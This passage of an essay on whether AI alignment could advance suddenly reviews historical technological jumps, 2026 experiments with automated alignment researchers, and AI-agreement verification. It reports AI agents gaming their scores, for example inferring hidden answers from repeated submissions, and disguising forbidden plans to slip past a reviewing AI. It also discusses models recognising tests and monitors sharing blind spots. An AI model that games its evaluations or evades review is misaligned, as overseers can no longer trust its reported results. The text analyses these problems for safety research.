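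In the group's own example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. In general, if a measure that was growing by *g* units a year rises from *v*₀ to *v*₁ in *t* years, the jump in years is

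(*v*₁ − *v*₀)/*g* − *t*.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Some of the records are too patchy for even a large jump to mean much. Excluding those, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*): an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor from 1987.

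These clear, century-sized jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 1% chance of one in any decade. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They treat their figures as loose upper bounds. Although rare, the jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

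The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that fits the warship records better.

Several of the ten events had little to do with scientific discovery. The *Great Eastern* existed mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted to build it, and it lost money for years. Trends in a product's features, such as its size, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Somebody with enough money can often push one feature far ahead by neglecting the others. Alignment is probably more like the trends that jumped less, since a method that made a model safe but useless would not solve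 the problem.

Steady progress can also look sudden. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners and got faster every year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because they could not fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times faster than the best liner. Anyone who had been following aeroplanes could have seen this coming, but an alignment breakthrough has to surprise most experts. Grace connects only two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, with major changes in basic science.

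AI Impacts also looked at two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. This is weak evidence about AI in general, particularly because the image data covered only a few years.

### A fairer sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was compiled without regard to how suddenly they had advanced. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had advanced discontinuously, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the sample, seemed big.

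That looks close to the AI Impacts figure of 32%, the share of its trends (12 of 38) with a clear jump of more than a century's progress. But the two studies used different methods. AI Impacts picked cases where it suspected a jump and then required numerical evidence, while Sempere applied a looser test, personal judgement, to a more typical set of technologies. Of the eight technologies in both studies, Sempere considered nearly all to be plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three.

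Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 big jumps would pass the stricter test, which leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first jump came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for technologies older than that. This suggests a rate of about 1% a year for technologies of that kind, and about 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random. The second figure matches the one from AI Impacts, though it depends on Sempere's guess.

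Sempere guessed that there was a 30% chance that AI was the kind of technology that jumps and, if so, a 2% chance of a jump each year. Together these give about a 5% chance of a jump in ten years. Sempere's guess was based partly on the possibility that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been a jump. Others replied that GPT-3 had followed a known trend in which larger models made better predictions.

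All these rates are far below the illustrative rate of one alignment breakthrough every 20 years. But an alignment breakthrough does not have to advance the field by a century, so breakthroughs should be more common than the historical counts suggest. The counts do not show how much more common, which is a reason to look at how particular surprises happened.

### Nuclear energy, 1933–1942

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the full sentence, which referred only to the means and knowledge then available. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) omitted that qualification and reported that experiments had shown such hopes to be moonshine.

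Rutherford had good reasons. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. Even if each proton had needed just 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenters would have put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out.

According to *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993), Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, took the remark as a personal challenge. He soon thought of a way round the problem. If a neutron could split an atom, and that atom released two more neutrons, they could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. A little over 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and nobody would have to keep firing particles at it.

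But Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. The device in his 1934 patent application relied on carbon, beryllium and clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and would not have worked. Other experts grew more pessimistic. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at it and thought they were making heavier elements. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that firing neutrons at uranium produced barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken in two. Frisch confirmed this by experiment on 13 January 1939, as did a team at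 Columbia University on 25 January, and several other laboratories soon followed.

Experts still disagreed about what it would lead to. Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. He explained that he meant the possibility was remote, about 10%, but his colleague Isidor Rabi did not consider 10% remote. By April, experiments in Paris and New York suggested that each split released two or more neutrons on average. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

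That was nine years after Rutherford's speech and four after the discovery of fission. People had been arguing about atomic energy for decades, so the goal was no surprise. Badash and colleagues explain that the optimists had expected to improve known processes, and that scientists did not believe an atom could break into large pieces. Rutherford was right about every method he knew of, but he may have given too little weight to methods nobody had found yet.

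The nuclear bombs of 1945 were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests this is because matter stores roughly 100,000 times more nuclear energy than chemical energy. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. An early bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton.

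### Superconductors, and the one that has not come

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, and it worked at about 4 kelvin (K), or −269°C. Over the next 75 years they raised the record temperature slowly, by about 0.41 K a year, and the leading theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 K.

In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 35 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this 26 years ahead of trend. The next year a similar ceramic reached 93 K. That 58 K rise took one year instead of the roughly 141 it would have taken at the old rate, a jump of 140 years.

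The first ceramic superconductor made the smaller jump but surprised theorists more, because it showed them a new class of materials to search. Progress then became much faster, at about 5.7 K a year. Grace finds the same pattern elsewhere. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thinks it needs checking, but it suggests that one surprise often brings more progress soon afterwards.

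A sudden advance does not guarantee that progress will continue. Engineers have long wanted a superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure, because it could carry power without losses or cooling. If the record had risen by 5.7 K every year from 93 K in 1987, it would have reached room temperature, about 293 K, around 2022. Instead, the record at normal pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for decades. Sabine's Newsletter reports that researchers in Texas have now reached 151 K, which is still −122°C.

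How much higher the critical temperature of superconductors can go is an open question, even for conventional superconductors, which theorists understand best. *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?* (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) studies this conventional type. Long stalls happen in other fields too. AI Impacts found that the land speed record did not improve for 27 years after 1970 and the record for the tallest structure stood for 46 years from 1963.

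### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when a fungus in his laboratory stopped bacteria from growing. Doctors first treated a patient with it in 1941. American companies began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944, and it quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although penicillin might have been expected to cause one. The sharpest drop put deaths about five years ahead of trend. It came around 1940, two years before the US had enough domestically produced penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of the drop.

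The earlier syphilis treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured over 90% of patients who completed it. It took about a year and had serious side effects, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. On those figures, it cured about 23 of every 100 people who started. Penicillin took about eight days, nearly everyone could finish it, and it cured 80–85%. The arsenic drugs had been a huge improvement on mercury only a generation earlier, so penicillin continued a period of rapid progress.

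Penicillin therefore helped mainly by making a cure easier to complete. Alignment could advance similarly. If developers already had a good method but skipped it because it was slow or made their models less useful, a version without those drawbacks might do more good than a new idea. Such an advance might never cause a sudden jump in what the best laboratory can do.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had several surprises in quick succession. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

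By July, the AI model Fable had helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns functions made of polynomials that turn each point in a space into another point. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can always reverse the function. Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, a mathematician need only calculate the determinant and show that the function sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the counterexample extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by a brute-force search.

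Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a particular function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, according to its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

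Three famous mathematical problems that had been open for 80, 87 and 167 years were solved within about six months. This looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single lucky find. The historical counts describe research by people, and Sempere accepted that they might not apply once AI did the research. If AI can now search for proofs much better than people can, a rate of one big surprise per thousand years is not a reliable basis for predicting progress in mathematics.

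The change has not reached every problem. P versus NP and several other Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, were still open in late November. Some work advanced in smaller steps. AI-assisted searches using a technique from 2006 raised one record in the study of elliptic curves from 29 to 32 between August and November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

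### What the sudden advances had in common

In the fastest cases, researchers could test a claimed advance quickly and decisively. Frisch confirmed fission within days. A physicist who doubted that the new ceramics were superconductors could cool a sample and measure its resistance. Penicillin's effect on syphilis deaths was harder to isolate, because other treatments and the public health campaign were also affecting the number of deaths.

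Some alignment work has tests like this. Kutasov and colleagues could see within one set of experiments how far their training had cut misbehaviour. Researchers who plant a fault in a model can also find out quickly whether a new interpretability method detects it. Such a test is much less likely for the most important question, whether a system smarter than its overseers has the right aims, and it is not clear that people could recognise success there at all. A quick test is also not enough to produce a breakthrough, since physicists could identify a room-temperature superconductor in an afternoon but have not found one.

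Most of the sudden advances also removed a single obstacle. Szilard had worked out the principle of a chain reaction and lacked only an element that would release enough neutrons. The Riemann hypothesis is one precise statement, so a proof would settle the whole problem.

Alignment seems to pose several problems. Developers have to give a model the right aims, check that it has them, and make sure that it passes them on when it helps build its successor. Suppose that each of these problems has a 10% chance of a sudden solution in the next decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is suddenly solved is then 27% (1 − 0.9³), but the chance that all three are is only 0.1%. Ngo and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right, Ngo that a surprise is a serious possibility and Yudkowsky not to count on surprises to solve the whole problem. The odds would be much better if one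 discovery solved all three, and a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internals might help with that.

Even if a problem has a simple solution, progress on it may not be sudden. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that AI might leap ahead because intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It notes in response that people have invented many simple things, but sudden jumps in progress are rare. The same objection applies to the hope that alignment will advance suddenly because it has one simple solution.

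Scientists also had earlier results to combine. Hahn had been separating radioactive elements since 1904, and his method was so well tested that he could trust it even when a result seemed absurd. Chemists already understood chain reactions, and physicists had known about the neutron since 1932. When Hahn and Strassmann supplied the missing fact, Szilard saw what it meant almost immediately.

Alignment may fit this pattern better than the other two. In a few years the field has produced many partial results, including ways to read parts of a model's internals, detect some lies and influence character through training. Few people have had time to try combining them, but AI systems can read all of this work and test many combinations. Still, the results may exist for years without anyone seeing how they fit together. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the uranium in Fermi's experiments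 might be breaking into large fragments, and physicists ignored the idea for four years.

These common features are suggestive at best, because they come mainly from successes. Testing whether they favour sudden advances would require counting the problems that had all three and still went unsolved for decades. The Riemann hypothesis was itself one such problem until November 2026.

### From discovery to use

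A discovery can come as a complete surprise and still take years to have much effect.

| Advance | First success | Practical or lasting use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph | 1858 cable, which worked for about a month | Second working cable, 1866 | 8 years |
| Penicillin | Discovery, 1928 | Mass production, 1942–44 | 14–16 years |
| Nuclear energy | Discovery of fission, 1938 | First reactor, 1942; first bombs, 1945 | 4–7 years |

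The delays depended heavily on effort. The telegraph was delayed mostly by a lack of money and support. Fleming thought penicillin was suitable only for surface infections, and others did not show that it could cure infected mice until 1940. Work on fission moved faster because physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and the American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build one before Germany did.

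An alignment method would probably spread faster than any of these, since developers can copy software and need no new factories. They would still have to test it on their largest models. If it changed the start of training, they would have to wait for the next big training run or begin one early. They might also disagree about whether it worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have already reported quite different results from training models on documents about aligned AI.

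This delay reduces the chance that a breakthrough will be usable in time. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and alignment breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of 0.05 a year. If developers could use a breakthrough immediately, the chance of one arriving in time would be about 14%. If they needed a year to test and install it, only breakthroughs in the first two years would help, and the chance would fall to about 10%. If they needed two years, it would be about 5%.

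An agreement that delayed dangerous AI by a year would make up for a one-year delay in using an alignment breakthrough. It could matter even more if the slowdown began just after the breakthrough, because its benefit would no longer depend on luck. Developers would already know what they needed the time for.

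## Whether AI can do the alignment research, and whether anyone could recognise success

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. A company could run thousands of copies at once, which might make alignment breakthroughs much more common than the historical record suggests. But the extra research is useful only if somebody can tell which results are right. In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic avoided this difficulty by choosing problems that a computer could score.

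### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers cannot yet practise supervising AI that is smarter than they are, so they use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in place of the superhuman AI. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model is trained on those labels. The strong model copies the mistakes if the training method is poor, but a good method gets it to use what it had already learned and outperform the weak model.

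In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe giving this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The teacher and student were small, freely downloadable models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

The agents tried to maximise the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the accuracy it would reach by learning from the correct answers, the score is

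(*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*).

For example, the teacher might be right 60% of the time, and the student might reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A student that reached 64.6% would have recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reached 79.4% would have recovered 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

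The comparison was uneven, because the people only tuned existing methods and had less time. If they worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in its later experiment, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, which is similar to what the agents cost.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox and shared its findings on a forum. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot. Otherwise the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse with a fixed workflow. Some of their methods were odd, such as keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, which recovered 0.75 of the gap.

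The best method also worked on two other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in checking maths and 0.47 in checking code. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the coding results worse.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. They also suspect that the test didn't show Sonnet 4's full ability, because they had it choose between two answers without reasoning first. The best method might still work on a production model, but this trial provides no evidence that it would.

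### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which AI model had written each program and how reliable that model was. In another case, an agent trained many students with different random settings, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next round.

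Agents also cheated by working out correct answers from their scores. They could not see the test's answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting score. If an agent changed its prediction on one question and the score went up, the new answer was right. On a test of 1,000 questions with the 20-point gap in the example above, one extra correct answer would raise the score by 0.005. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure of.

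None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was as tight as about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But agents that didn't cheat also used the test scores to guide their search, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh data. The results on maths and code are better evidence.

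### Ten known failures

In August Anthropic published the follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Claude found fixes for ten known alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip.

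A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five public benchmarks. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a method does poorly on any one benchmark. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The program rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

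The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the automated audits.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. Those figures exaggerate the difference. The 20% is an average of six people's proposals, while the agents' figure uses only the best attempt from each run, typically out of about 150. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

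The people also had no chance to see a result and improve on it. Chen and colleagues therefore take the comparison as a reason to divide the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods. They found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

The agents mostly improved on published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This looks more like the many small gains that Garriga-Alonso expects than a breakthrough. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods scored much higher for novelty than the human ideas. The winning method for power seeking did much better in the audits than the agents' usual method, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

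Chen and colleagues also tried out a step that many plans depend on, having one model align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was picking the best of more than 50 attempts, using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's full training also has to prevent many faults besides these ten. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

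A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those became a reported result. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. The monitor and the agents both ran on Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed cheating that Opus 4.8 does not recognise.

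The benchmarks covered failures that people had already noticed and learned to measure. They could not reveal a new failure or a very rare one, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work. Five agents can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours, but they would need 90 days if each run took three days.

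### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Both experiments relied on crisp tasks, whose answers people or programs can check. On fuzzy tasks, competent experts may disagree about what counts as success. Leike wrote about this distinction in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in 2024. Writing code for an experiment is mostly crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could persuade developers to trust a dangerous model even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to deceive them. People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably. They can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. The danger comes from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists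 in the 19th century widely believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon it. Alignment researchers might discover such a mistake only after releasing a misaligned AI.

Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring its abilities and adjusting the training. The equivalent for alignment would be to put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and see whether it did. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal. That is difficult when nobody knows the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had them in the April experiment, so they could calculate the score, but nobody would know *s* or *c* in the formula for a question that only a superhuman model could answer.

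AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, treats their relative speed as a key question. In the earlier example, dangerous AI was three years away and good enough alignment methods were five years away. If AI made capabilities research three times as fast but alignment research only one and a half times as fast, dangerous AI would arrive in one year and the alignment methods in three years and four months. The gap would grow from two years to two years and four months. To close it, AI would have to make alignment research five times as fast.

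### How errors could build up

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents help people judge whether the next model is safe, that model then helps judge the one after it, and so on. Each round produces an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

People get such estimates wrong too, but mistakes by AI may be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes people seldom make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

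Even sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and all ten are uninformative, the risk is about 5% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%), roughly 50 times higher. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share a mistaken assumption because they have the same weights.

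Mistakes could also pass from one model to the next. If each round had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned model, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds. After such a mistake, a misaligned model would be helping to assess its successors.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on similar work that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, but to trust this they would need to predict when skills carry over. They could also use scalable oversight, which splits a hard judgement into easier ones. For example, two AIs might debate a claim until they reach a single point that a person can settle. Current versions do not deal well with pieces of evidence that share the same hidden weaknesses, and some of the smaller judgements will still be hard.

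The paper proposes testing both approaches on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Non-experts could use AI to judge work that an expert can mark. Agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could use AI to look for them.

### AI as a checker

Some researchers are more hopeful because checking work is often easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims this is true of academic research, including alignment research. Wen and colleagues say that in the April experiment, in which Leike took part, they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. But they expect some methods to be harder to check if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest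 also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

AI could do some of the checking. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model. People could ask the system, for example, whether that model has an objective it would not admit to. The system would turn the question into something testable and produce the data to answer it. Such a specialist might share fewer of the model's blind spots than a second copy of the model would. But it would learn partly from tasks with verified answers, so developers would still be relying on its skill carrying over to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

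Much useful alignment work is also crisp, or well specified. Wen and colleagues argue that this work takes up time people could spend on riskier ideas that need human judgement. Agents could free up that time even if they never became good at fuzzy tasks. They would help more if they found a weak-to-strong method that worked on all kinds of tasks, because people could then act as the weak teachers and train agents to do fuzzy research.

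Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that seems clear-cut involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than ordinary science, which is itself harder to evaluate than research that only has to improve a number. He takes some comfort in other fields having similar problems, because many people will be trying to solve them. But solutions from those fields could come too late if AI automates capabilities research first.

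### A checked proof and a passed test

Mathematicians could accept the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting the AI or understanding the whole proof, because they only had to trust the checking program and check that the proof was of the right statement. But nobody knows how to write "this system reliably pursues what its users intend" as a mathematical statement. Researchers might prove something narrower, such as that a program can never open certain files, but this would not show that the model had the right aims.

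If agents announced a new training method, researchers would probably test the resulting model. But the model may suspect it is being tested, as with Mythos 5.2. If aligned and misaligned models are both certain to pass, the results cannot distinguish them. A developer who initially saw a 20% chance of a hidden fault should still put it at 20% after a thousand passes. But if a misaligned model had an independent 10% chance of failing each test, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50, so 50 passes would be strong evidence of alignment. A few tests that the model cannot recognise may therefore provide more evidence than thousands of recognisable ones.

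A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason without trying to deceive anyone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention an AI that learned to play a video game where the goal was to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Only a level with the coin somewhere else could reveal the difference.

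Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test of motives on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Both results may be right, because the two models were trained differently, but they show why other researchers would need to test a claimed breakthrough on models that its discoverers had not used.

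### Predicting what training will do

If researchers could predict what training does to a model, they would have less need to rely on good behaviour in tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt at a theory of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been verbal. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking whatever the grader rewards.

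*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough.

A toy calculation shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose each training step in which a strategy succeeds makes it 5% more common, and a developer divides 100 steps equally among ten tasks. A trick that works on only one task succeeds in ten steps and becomes about 1.6 times as common. Pleasing the grader works on every task, so it succeeds in all 100 steps and becomes about 131 times as common. It would overtake the trick even if it started out 50 times rarer. With only two tasks, the trick would succeed in 50 steps and become about 11 times as common, and pleasing the grader would stay behind if it started out 50 times rarer.

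Some people hope that training AI agents on a wider range of tasks will make them good at fuzzy research such as alignment, but the same variety might teach them to pursue approval more than correct answers.

Van der Weij and colleagues have tested their framework on several models and kinds of training. A harder test would be to publish, before a leading model's training begins, predictions of how its traits will change. Researchers would still need a reliable way to measure those traits, and a model that detected the measurement could distort the results.

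### What would count as a breakthrough

A convincing result would come from a test in which only an outsider knew the answers. If AI agents invented a way to read a model's aims from its internals, an independent body could prepare 40 large models, give hidden aims to roughly half, chosen at random, and train those models to conceal them. The method's developers would fix every setting in advance and then identify the models with hidden aims. They would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of classifying at least 38 correctly by guessing. If the new method did that well and existing methods did little better than chance on the same models, the agents would have found something new.

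The method would also have to work on the next generation of models without further tuning, and after long reinforcement learning. It would have to help people oversee models more capable than themselves. Researchers could test part of this by giving the method to non-experts who could not find the faults unaided, then checking their findings against experts' answers. In the weak-to-strong problem, a comparable result would be a method that recovered nearly all of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model. It would have to do so on several production models, including on fuzzy tasks that experts could mark but the weak teacher could not.

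Faults that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. The best evidence that a detection method works would therefore come from using it to find an unsuspected aim in a model that everyone thought was sound. If the method also predicted where that aim would cause misbehaviour, researchers could set up that situation safely and see whether the model misbehaved.

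## Whether cheating on an AI agreement could be detected

Governments need to know roughly what each other's AI developers are doing, whether they rely on a treaty or on deterrence. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Cheating is hardest to detect when a government organises it, because the government can tell its companies what to say and use its spies to protect them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for this kind of opponent in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of verification methods for MIRI.

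### Counting chips

Nearly every plan for detecting cheating starts with chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and very few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The other ingredients of training are harder to track, because electricity has many uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

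Large data centres show up on satellite images, but inspectors could not count on finding every one. An H100 AI chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to about 7 megawatts before cooling. That is as much as several thousand homes use, but many factories use more. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres.

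Inspectors can check whether registered chips are still in place by sampling a small number of them. If a country registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Chips that never reached the register are a much bigger problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Public estimates of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025 differ by about 50%. An agreement should do better than export controls, because China would have promised to help, but all these chips would already be in place when it began.

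### Six layers

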